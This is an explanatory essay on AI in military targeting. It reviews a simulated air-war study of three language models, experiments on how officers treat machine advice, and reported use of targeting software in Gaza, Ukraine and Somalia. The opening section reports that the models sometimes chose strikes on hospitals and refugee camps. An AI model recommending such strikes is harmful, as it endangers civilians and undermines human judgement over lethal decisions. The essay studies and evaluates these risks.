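Software that can recognise a hospital may still recommend bombing it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined this in simulated air wars with three general-purpose language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a crisis for 14 turns. Each country picked three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of these actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a refugee camp and a hospital, and five on "dual-use" targets, such as a bridge and a power facility, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, split equally between settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

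| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

The number of civilian strikes varied so much between runs that only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is statistically reliable. The models hardly differed on dual-use strikes, and the region mattered much less than the model. Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths expected from a strike on each civilian or dual-use target, based on three real attacks on similar places, so that a bridge counted as 5 and a hospital as 210. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the last five. A short test might therefore miss behaviour that appears only after a long exchange.

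Six countries each took three actions on each of 14 turns, making 252 choices per simulation. Random choices would have produced about 42 civilian strikes, but even LLaMA-3.1, the worst of the three models, chose fewer than four. The models clearly avoided civilian targets most of the time, but not reliably enough for a task in which one bombed hospital is a catastrophe. The dual-use strikes are harder to judge because some attacks on bridges and power stations are lawful, and the simulation gave no way to establish which ones were.

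Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, that the prompts need more testing, and that there was no group of human officers for comparison. People in war games sometimes bomb hospitals too, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether the models did worse than human officers would have. The models are also several generations old, and they played national leaders, which is a different job from ranking 31 candidate targets for an artillery officer.

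A more basic difference from the lorry in the yard is that the experiment's civilian options had names like "Refugee Camp" and "Civilian Hospital", so the models didn't have to work out what they were attacking. The experiment measures restraint when targets are clearly labelled. A model with perfect restraint would still recommend striking the repair workshop if its input described it as an ammunition store.

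*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) says that the companies that make the models don't fill this gap, because the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell leave out international law and military decision support. Sarah Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht. They argue that testers should examine the model, data, screen, operators and chain of command together, at the speed of a real operation. Such a test is more demanding than a benchmark, but its results are much closer to what a commander needs to know.

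### Software that looks for civilians

The same techniques could help protect people if developers used them to look for civilians instead of launchers. A program could count people in a market, detect a new playground at a barracks, or compare this month's image of a site with the one on file and flag any differences. Analysts rarely have time to recheck thousands of old entries, but software could do it every night. This is perhaps the best argument that AI in targeting could help with the problem of the three-year-old file, because a change that the program detects is new evidence.

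Software might also reveal harm away from the site of a strike. Geairon, in *Deciding under algorithms*, gives the example of an electrical substation that supplies both an army and a city. Without a model of the grid, planners would know that a strike might cause a blackout, but they could only guess how long it would last and how far it would spread. A simulation could estimate how long the power would be off and which hospitals and water pumps would lose it. Operators of civilian power grids already use similar tools. Geairon warns that wartime data leaves out improvised repairs and informal aid routes, and that a precise-looking number can hide these gaps.

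The main official evidence that US forces are doing some of this is in the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The centre, which the Pentagon set up to reduce civilian harm, built a layer of information about the civilian environment for Maven and adapted an Army AI assistant to help staff analyse such information. In the 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise, the assistant cut the time civil-affairs staff needed to validate it by 97 per cent.

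This is encouraging, and the other Army corps asked for access. But the figure measures only time, and the report doesn't show whether the staff found more schools, caught more outdated entries or changed any decision to strike. Shoker and Dorsey add that nobody has independently verified the claim, and that a tool for protecting civilians may simply speed up the targeting process it was supposed to check. They describe the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties as poor and contested. A fair test would have analysts look for schools and clinics missing from the file, with and without the assistant, and count how many they found.

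Mistakes by software that looks for signs of civilians would usually be less dangerous than mistakes by a target detector. If it wrongly reports a school, the force loses some time checking again. The opposite error is dangerous because an officer may take a report of no civilians as proof that there are none. Cameras can't see families sheltering in a basement, and a building that looks empty at noon may be full at night. In such cases, it would be safer for the display to read "no recent information" than "clear".

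Someone also has to find out that the workshop moved in, enter it in the system and check the entry again next year. The American centre that built the civilian layer had about 40 staff for this and its other work in January 2025, and nine by the end of that September. CCOE, a NATO-accredited centre that works on relations between armed forces and civilians, examined how the alliance analyses the civil environment. Its *NATO CIMIC Analysis and Assessment Capability* (2026) calls data quality a serious constraint and reports that users widely describe Maven as "underused and poorly understood".

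## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Accurate software protects civilians only if the officer who reviews its target nominations responds to them sensibly. The officer can approve a bad nomination because it came from a machine, or ignore a good warning because it came from a machine. Few experiments on either mistake have used military tasks, and even fewer have tested soldiers.

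### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, has an opposite called algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define aversion as discarding an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm deserves trust. Whether an officer who accepts or rejects most of the software's nominations shows either tendency depends on how good the software is. Accepting every nomination from flawless software, for example, is not bias. An experimenter therefore has to know the right answers to measure either tendency, which is much easier with pictures of aircraft than with real targets in a war.

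Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the officer approves a strike on the lorry full of drainpipes because the software labelled it "rocket launcher". In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The officer might overlook a real launcher that the software scored too low to display, or take the lack of a warning about a nearby school as permission to attack.

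Aversion can also kill civilians, for example if software correctly identifies a clinic but the officer believes an informant instead. Researchers partly blame automation bias for the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, and they blame aversion for the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College warns in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* that distrust can also slow the approval of targets, which would lose the speed the software offers.

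### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports the most direct test of automation bias in future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy. They had a guide to the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022. To make the groups similar, they chose people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

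Participants began with five untimed practice pictures and received immediate feedback. They then saw ten pictures, five easier and five harder, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After their first answer, they usually received advice and could keep or change that answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and half of it was wrong. They described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, but both groups were wrong equally often.

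The main comparison covers only the easier pictures, because some of the harder ones hid a feature completely, so participants could not have checked the advice. On the easier pictures, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, raised the rates to 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

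Even the adjusted figures include people whose first answer was wrong and matched the bad advice. The last row of the table estimates how often wrong advice led people to change a right answer. The lower end of each range assumes that every first answer was right, and the upper end assumes that first answers were as accurate as in practice.

| Trials included | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier pictures with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
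| Those with wrong AI advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Those where wrong AI advice contradicted a right answer (estimate) | 8–10% | 18–35% |

The cadets did at least twice as well as the public on every measure. One possible reason is that they were better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but a score based on five pictures is a crude measure of skill.

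Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, helps to explain the result. That is plausible, but their analysis gives it little support. After they adjusted for group membership, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The academy also selects its students, and 72 per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample.

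The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when it was not (4.6 per cent), but whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. The researchers regard the cadets' greater willingness to follow a well-tested adviser as a healthy response to evidence of reliability. In the experiment, however, the description was worthless, and the cadets could not verify it. An officer who responded the same way would be vulnerable to a company that exaggerated how thoroughly it had tested its product.

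### How the study counted aversion

The study reports almost identical rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. Both are far higher than the rates at which the groups followed bad advice, but they may overstate how often people ignored good advice. The researchers counted aversion whenever someone did not switch after receiving correct advice, which seems to include people who already had the right answer.

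The cadets' numbers make this almost certain. Half of the AI's advice was right, so the cadets received right advice in about 258 of the easier trials, and the researchers recorded aversion in 229 of these. If all 229 were refusals to correct a mistake, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong at least 89 per cent of the time. At their practice accuracy of 77 per cent, about 199 of the first answers would have been right. If those were counted as aversion, only about 30 of the 229 were real refusals.

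Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is narrow and cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. They still conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their reluctance to take good advice. The published figures can't support that conclusion. To test it, the researchers would need to look only at people whose first answer was wrong and compare how many in each group then accepted the right advice.

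The study has other limits. The participants were students looking at still pictures, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for very little course credit, and the median time to finish was 12 minutes. The two surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. The researchers reply that telling aircraft apart does not depend on knowledge of technology, but how people treat AI advice may depend on it. The design also could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

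### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's larger experiment, which tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, those with a little to trust it too much, and those with a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding of a subject.

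The results fitted that curve. People with the least background were slightly averse to AI advice, those with a little more showed automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make matters worse by making sceptical beginners overconfident.

The evidence for the top of the curve is weaker than the sample of 9,000 suggests. Only 25 people answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, so a high score mostly meant that someone had used AI products, could program or had heard a lot about AI. The researchers also did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with different backgrounds may have differed in other ways.

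Horowitz and Kahn defended the use of ordinary adults partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently. The later West Point result casts doubt on this. If cadets make this mistake half as often as their civilian peers, surveys of the public may exaggerate automation bias among soldiers.

### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that simulated drone warfare, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds apiece, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether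 to fire a missile. The researchers reminded everyone that a mistake could mean the suffering and death of children.

The robot's advice was random and contradicted the participant's answer half of the time, whether or not that answer was right. Since participants' first answers in the laboratory were right 72.1 per cent of the time, the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. Participants still switched to the robot's answer in 58.3 per cent of disagreements, and their accuracy in those cases fell to 53.8 per cent. Online, they switched in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. Participants also reversed their choice about the missile in about two-thirds of disagreements.

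It is reasonable for people to switch to an adviser's answer when they are only half sure of their own and believe the adviser is more reliable. The people who gave way to the robot had been only about half sure of their first answers, and the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to believe that the robot was reliable, and they never found out that it wasn't, because nobody told them the right answers.

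In many other laboratory studies, participants learn the right answer after each decision. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, people are then more willing to trust an accurate machine than an inaccurate one. A targeting officer may be more like the drone players, since it can take days or years to establish who died in a strike, and the officer who approved it may never learn the result.

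Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that researchers should repeat the work with trained personnel. The participants also showed some caution, as they were less willing to abandon an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", and those who were right at first were less likely to switch.

### Soldiers who prefer human sources

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest experimental study of military personnel, found the opposite tendency. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system for the study. The abstract, in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from software, especially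 when heavy collateral damage was expected. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars have repeated the fear of rubber-stamping so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

He is right that scholars should test the assumption, and this experiment is closer to real targeting than experiments with pictures of aircraft. But comparing approval rates for two sources doesn't show whether the approvals were correct. Suppose officers approve 80 per cent of the strikes that humans recommend and 70 per cent of those that software recommends, when only 60 per cent of the strikes in each group are lawful. They trust the software less than they trust their colleagues, but they trust both too much. It is also debatable whether reluctance to kill many civilians on a machine's recommendation is an error.

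In an Australian experiment, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 12 video clips to 81 trainee officers who played the gunner of a remote weapon. In each clip, a person approached or walked past friendly troops, perhaps holding a rifle, a phone or a camera, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of an object detector, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often trainees chose correctly.

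The researchers had told the trainees that the labels might be wrong, so the trainees may have ignored them altogether. With 81 people and several versions of each scene, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Still, it is useful evidence that people do not always give weight to what a machine displays.

Surveys also suggest that soldiers are cautious about AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges read descriptions of AI systems with varying features. Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study, compared robot and human advisers in military decisions with an ethical dilemma. Participants often doubted that a computer could understand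 morality, and none of those with the robot described following it blindly.

Officers' stated trust in AI may not predict how they act after a month of night shifts. The Army targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" had also begun as a sceptic. Lushenko asked about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether a country should use force, and argues that the same attitudes probably apply to tactical decisions. But a lieutenant clearing a queue of targets works under very different pressures from a general discussing war.

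### When people can check for themselves

These results seem to conflict partly because the participants had very different chances to check the advice. In Holbrook's simulation, the evidence disappeared before the robot gave its advice, and people usually deferred to it. Kahn's participants could compare the easier pictures with a guide, and followed wrong advice much less often. The Australian trainees could see the person in the video throughout, and the labels had no measurable effect.

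If the same pattern holds, automation bias would be a greater danger with the database entry on the yard than with the label on the lorry. An officer with a clear image of the lorry may notice the drainpipes and overrule the label, but has little evidence to check the yard's entry against and may defer to it, as the drone players deferred to the robot.

This explanation is tentative, because the experiments also differed in their participants, warnings and how competent the adviser seemed. Kahn and colleagues could test it with their existing data by comparing how often people followed wrong advice on the easier pictures and on the harder ones, which had a hidden feature. Their published error count excludes the harder pictures.

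It also doesn't account for the Israeli result. Participants in that experiment held back most when many civilians might die, which suggests that the stakes matter too. But Holbrook's participants also believed the stakes were high, and most of them still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. Professional experience may explain some of the difference. The experiments also tested different things, since the Israeli one compared a machine with a human source and Holbrook's tested whether people would abandon their own answer.

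### Why better software can make people less watchful

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that checks on accurate software rarely find an error, and even a conscientious reviewer may start to skim after several shifts without finding one. If each check takes a minute, the average time between errors is two minutes when half of the machine's advice is wrong, 50 minutes when 2 per cent is wrong, and more than 16 hours when 0.1 per cent is wrong.

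Skimming machine advice may be sensible in many jobs. If a warehouse program is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the occasional wrong parcel costs less than a full-time checker. In targeting, one missed error can kill a family, so the check may be worth 16 hours of somebody's time even though nearly all of those hours feel pointless.

Reviewers may also lose the ability to check the machine's advice. Dobos and colleagues describe the fear of "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave ethical decisions to machines gradually become worse at making them. The same could happen to an analyst who no longer practises telling launchers from lorries. A 12-minute experiment cannot detect either change.

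The experiments may therefore underestimate how much people would rely on good software. Half of the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, so a participant who checked the easier pictures would soon have seen the adviser make an obvious mistake. An officer whose software has been right 200 times in a row has no such recent evidence that it can be wrong.

### Tested remedies

Governments mention training more than any other remedy. By October 2024, about 60 countries had endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI that calls on them to train personnel to understand these systems and to reduce automation bias. The West Point result is consistent with a benefit from training but doesn't prove one, because the cadets differed from the public in too many other ways. A stronger test would give the AI course to a random half of a class before the aircraft task and to the other half afterwards.

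Warnings have had mixed results. Holbrook's robot introduced itself as fallible, and most people followed it anyway. The Australian trainees were also warned, and the labels then made no measurable difference. If labels have no effect, wrong ones do no harm, but correct ones don't help either. In one of the two scenes, the trainees were much more likely to make the wrong choice if the approaching person held a camera than if he held a rifle. A correct label might have kept some trainees from shooting the man with the camera if they had trusted it.

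Another common proposal is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. All participants in Holbrook's and Kahn's experiments did this, so deciding first does not prevent people from deferring to the machine. But neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so the size of any benefit is unknown. The method also fits cueing poorly, because the officer learns from the cue itself that the software has found something suspicious. A headquarters could at least hide the label and the score until the officer had written down what was in the image.

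Interface designers can also force people to think about a decision themselves. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in AI advice about planning healthy meals. One version makes people wait and deliberate before the advice appears, and another shows the advice only if they ask for it. The meal-planning task could not show whether either would work for someone with a queue of targets and an impatient commander.

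Making the machine seem less human only slightly reduces how often people defer to it. In Holbrook's online experiment, people reversed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with an expressive humanoid robot and in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box. Targeting software generally resembles the plain machine, so removing human features would not offer much protection.

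The evidence on explanations is the most contested. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information eliminated the gap between approvals of human and machine recommendations and, according to the abstract, also led to more thoughtful evaluation. However, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti favour designs that make users question the output and verify it independently.

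The important measure for civilians is how many wrong strikes an explanation prevents. A higher approval rate might simply mean that officers feel more comfortable. In the lorry example, showing how old the yard's entry is would help more than adding another reason to believe the label.

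## What is known from use in Gaza, Ukraine, Somalia and Iran

Armies control most of the wartime records that could show how officers treat machine advice when lives depend on it. Outsiders have had to piece together how targeting software has been used in Gaza, Ukraine, Somalia and Iran from unnamed soldiers, official statements, company executives and groups that count the dead. These sources often contradict one another, and hardly anyone has been able to check them against the software's logs.

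### Gospel and the supply of targets

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called their May 2021 operation in Gaza the first AI war. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists three programs that Israeli forces reportedly used during the operation. Alchemist warned units in the field of possible attacks, Depth of Wisdom mapped the tunnels under Gaza, and Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings and other structures to bomb. The researchers say they could not independently verify such accounts.

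General Aviv Kochavi, then the chief of staff, set up a targeting unit in 2019 to find targets faster. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that he later said the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and the machine produced 100 in one day. Sustained for a year, that rate would be a 730-fold increase. In December 2022, however, Kochavi said the military now identified as many targets in a month as it once had in a year, a twelvefold increase. The two statements may refer to different places or periods, or the figure of 100 may come from an unusually productive day. Both figures are for nominated targets, which are not necessarily struck.

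After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the IDF reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. An Israeli colonel told The Jerusalem Post that AI had for the first time let the military assemble new targets faster than it attacked them. This surplus could have protected civilians if commanders had struck only the best-documented places. But one of the intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israel-based news sites, in November 2023 said there was no time to study a target in depth and that the military judged its staff by how many targets they generated. The IDF answered that Gospel only makes recommendations to intelligence researchers, and that operational and legal teams then examine the recommendations.

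### Lavender's scores

Unlike Gospel, which proposes places, Lavender scores people. The fullest account is Abraham's (2024) *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the same two outlets based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. As Nadibaidze and colleagues summarise it, the program learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for similar characteristics among Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the military wing of either group. The officers said that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects in the early weeks of the war, which is a count of people listed, not of people killed.

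The reported error rate of 10 per cent seems to be the share of flagged people who were wrongly marked, since it comes from samples of Lavender's list. Analysts checked these samples for the first two weeks of the war and stopped when one proved 90 per cent accurate. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people wrongly marked, even though Lavender would have flagged only about one civilian in 600.

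Nobody outside the military has audited the 10 per cent error rate. If the sample contained 100 names and ten were wrong, the true rate could plausibly lie between 5 and 18 per cent, or about 1,800 to 6,500 people on the full list. The analysts presumably checked the names against existing intelligence, so they would have missed any mistake that was also in that intelligence.

Some mistakes may have become more common as the war went on. Human Rights Watch examined Israeli military publications and found methods that could link someone to an armed group through repeated changes of phone or address, though it could not confirm Lavender's exact inputs. Many civilians would have fitted that pattern once the war had driven them from their homes.

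After the sample check, officers reportedly treated the list as an order. One told Abraham of spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, mainly to confirm that the person was male. At that speed, ten reviewers could get through all 37,000 names in less than two 12-hour shifts, compared with more than 50 shifts at ten minutes per name.

Lack of time may not fully explain why the officer spent only 20 seconds on each target. Fifty targets at that rate take less than 17 minutes, so an officer who handled dozens a day could have looked much longer at each one, unless other work filled the shift. The officer claimed to have had no value "apart from being a stamp of approval", which suggests that nobody expected the check to change the result.

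### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF disputes this account. In a June 2024 statement, it said that Gospel and Lavender only help analysts cross-reference intelligence, that human analysts always identify the target, and that an entry in Lavender does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts. It suggests that the designers meant Lavender to store intelligence about people of interest, but that officers may have used it to validate targets.

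The argument resumed in 2026 over *NAZA*, a documentary that interviews people described as former IDF intelligence staff. JNS's *'No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm'* reports a rebuttal by an unnamed Israeli military source, who described five stages before a strike. Intelligence staff compile and verify the information, separate planners prepare the attack, lawyers review the intelligence and the plan, and a commander approves or refuses. New information can then lead the commander to reconsider. The source said the film's interviewees typically describe only the preliminary intelligence stage.

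This is the most specific challenge to the account that approvals took seconds. It comes from the army rather than independent reporters and, like that account, relies on an unnamed person.

Both could be partly true. An intelligence officer might spend 20 seconds confirming a name, and planners and lawyers might then spend hours on the weapon, the building and the expected harm. In that case, the person's identity would have been checked for only 20 seconds, unless someone later went back to the evidence. The source said that lawyers review the intelligence, but the published account includes no times for any stage and no rejection rates. RUSI, a London defence institute, concluded in 2024 that outsiders could not fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems. It thought the evidence suggested, however, that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

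### Software output and commanders' rules

Many of the allegations about civilian deaths concern commanders' orders, which no test of Lavender's accuracy would cover. Two of Abraham's sources said the rules early in the war allowed an attack on a junior operative even if officers expected it to kill 15 or 20 civilians. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* adds that the military reportedly authorised strikes that could kill more than 100 civilians when the target was a top Hamas official. Three sources said the military used only unguided bombs against junior operatives, to save more expensive weapons.

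The Israeli military rejects these claims as well. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* reports that the military denies authorising strikes using fixed estimates, such as 20 civilians for a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander. In 2024 the military told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets, follows the rule of proportionality, and faces an enemy that deliberately operates among civilians.

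The table separates the two kinds of decision as the press investigations describe them.

| Step | What the software produced | What commanders decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing people | A score for each person | To treat the resulting list as an order |
| Checking | Nothing | To accept a check of about 20 seconds |
| Timing | An alert when a marked person came home | To bomb people in their homes |
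| Bystanders | Nothing | To accept up to 15 or 20 deaths for a junior operative |
| Weapon | Nothing | To use unguided bombs on junior operatives |

The difference matters a great deal for civilians. If an air force bombs 100 people from a list with a 10 per cent error rate, and each strike also kills two bystanders, far fewer than the alleged limit, it kills 210 civilians, of whom ten were wrongly identified and 200 were bystanders. Flawless software would prevent ten of the strikes and save 30 of those lives, unless the air force bombed someone else instead. A stricter limit on bystander deaths could save many more.

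The software may still have contributed to the harm. According to Abraham's sources, staff previously had to verify that someone was a senior operative, check the home address and establish when the person was there. This laborious process limited how often commanders could apply any rule, however permissive. Lavender reportedly supplied the names of thousands of suspected low-ranking operatives, and another program, Where's Daddy, tracked when those people went home. According to the copy of Abraham's article in the AI Incident Database, the army usually attacked them at night, with their whole families present.

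Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI generated targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The claim about speed fits what Israeli officers have said. The number of deaths AI made possible depends on how many junior operatives the military would have bombed without Lavender, which is much harder to establish.

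### Ukraine: sightings by people, delivery by software

In several of Ukraine's best-known systems, people find the target and the software passes it on. With Kropyva, which a volunteer group developed in 2014, a scout enters the enemy's coordinates on a tablet, and the application sends them to the nearest artillery battery and helps with the firing calculations. Delta, which the defence ministry created with NATO partners, gives commanders a live map that they combine with other intelligence to decide where to attack.

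Nadibaidze and colleagues collected the main claims about these systems up to September 2024:

| System | What it does | Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kropyva | Sends coordinates to artillery | 90–95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners use it | Ukrainian press |
| GIS Arta | Shares enemy positions and assigns artillery missions | It works like Uber | British press |
| Griselda | Gathers reports from satellites, drones, social media and hacked databases | Information passes through in 28 seconds | Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister |
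| Palantir's software | Combines satellite, heat-sensor and drone data | It is responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine | Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive |

Karp's company, Palantir, profits from the claim, and the researchers cite no count of strikes to support it. The claim and the figure for Kropyva could both be true if Palantir's software finds many of the targets and Kropyva directs the guns. Fedorov's 28 seconds covers only the time taken to deliver information. Some of that information comes from social media, where Russia could plant false reports, so the time people spend checking it matters at least as much.

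It is also uncertain how much of this is AI. Some experts describe systems like GIS Arta as traditional software, and Nadibaidze and colleagues could not establish which techniques these systems use. The researchers also found no clear account of how often commanders use Delta or with what results. Even less is public about Russia's systems. State-controlled media have described Acacia-M, which sends commanders an analysis of the battlefield, but the Russian military community debates whether the army can use such systems efficiently.

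In an estimate from Ukraine, the drone developer Ihor Matviyuk says automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets. Camouflage may be one reason to keep people at the start of the process. A scout who watches a tree line all day may notice fresh tracks or a supply lorry that a detector would not connect with a hidden gun.

Ukraine's experience gives good reason to think that software can shorten the time between a sighting and a shot. Ukrainian officials say this kind of data analysis helped their forces free several cities. But it provides little evidence of how dangerous it is to have machines nominate targets, because a person had often already identified the target. Much of the artillery war is also fought along a front that many civilians have fled, so a higher share of the objects there are military than in Gaza.

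### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of civilian harm. In December 2017, Project Maven's image-recognition models arrived at an airbase there used by US special forces, according to Shabibi, who relies on Katrina Manson's reporting. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, compares the two years before that date with the two years after it. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the counts behind the ratios in the table.

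| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

Most of the additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

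Even the higher rate could be due to chance. The two rates correspond to about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the risk to civilians in each strike had not changed, a difference at least that large would still appear about one time in four.

Even a clearer increase would not show that Maven was the cause, because the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and began using private contractors more widely. The Intercept (2025) reported that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting principles, and that counts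 of civilian casualties also rose across other US war zones.

Looser rules could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm per strike without AI. Maven might have made each strike safer while the new rules made it more dangerous, or Maven might have added to the danger, and the data are consistent with either possibility. In the investigation, Shabibi acknowledges the other factors and calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role, since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi also states that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, which is fair, but the same figures don't show that AI increased it.

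A Palantir spokesperson told the investigators that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply included no figures to support this. According to Manson's book, the first Maven models correctly detected less than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. They may have done better in Somalia, because developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. If so, the military may have tried the models where mistakes attracted the least attention.

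The result also depends on whose count of civilian deaths a researcher uses. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. Five deaths in 18 years are too few to detect a change in harm per strike.

Airwars' minimum counts for the four years around Maven's arrival add up to 104, more than its low estimate of 91 for the whole period. Airwars may have revised its records, or the newer analysis may include reports that the archived estimate left out as too weak. If it does, better local news coverage after 2017 could account for some of the rise.

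### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

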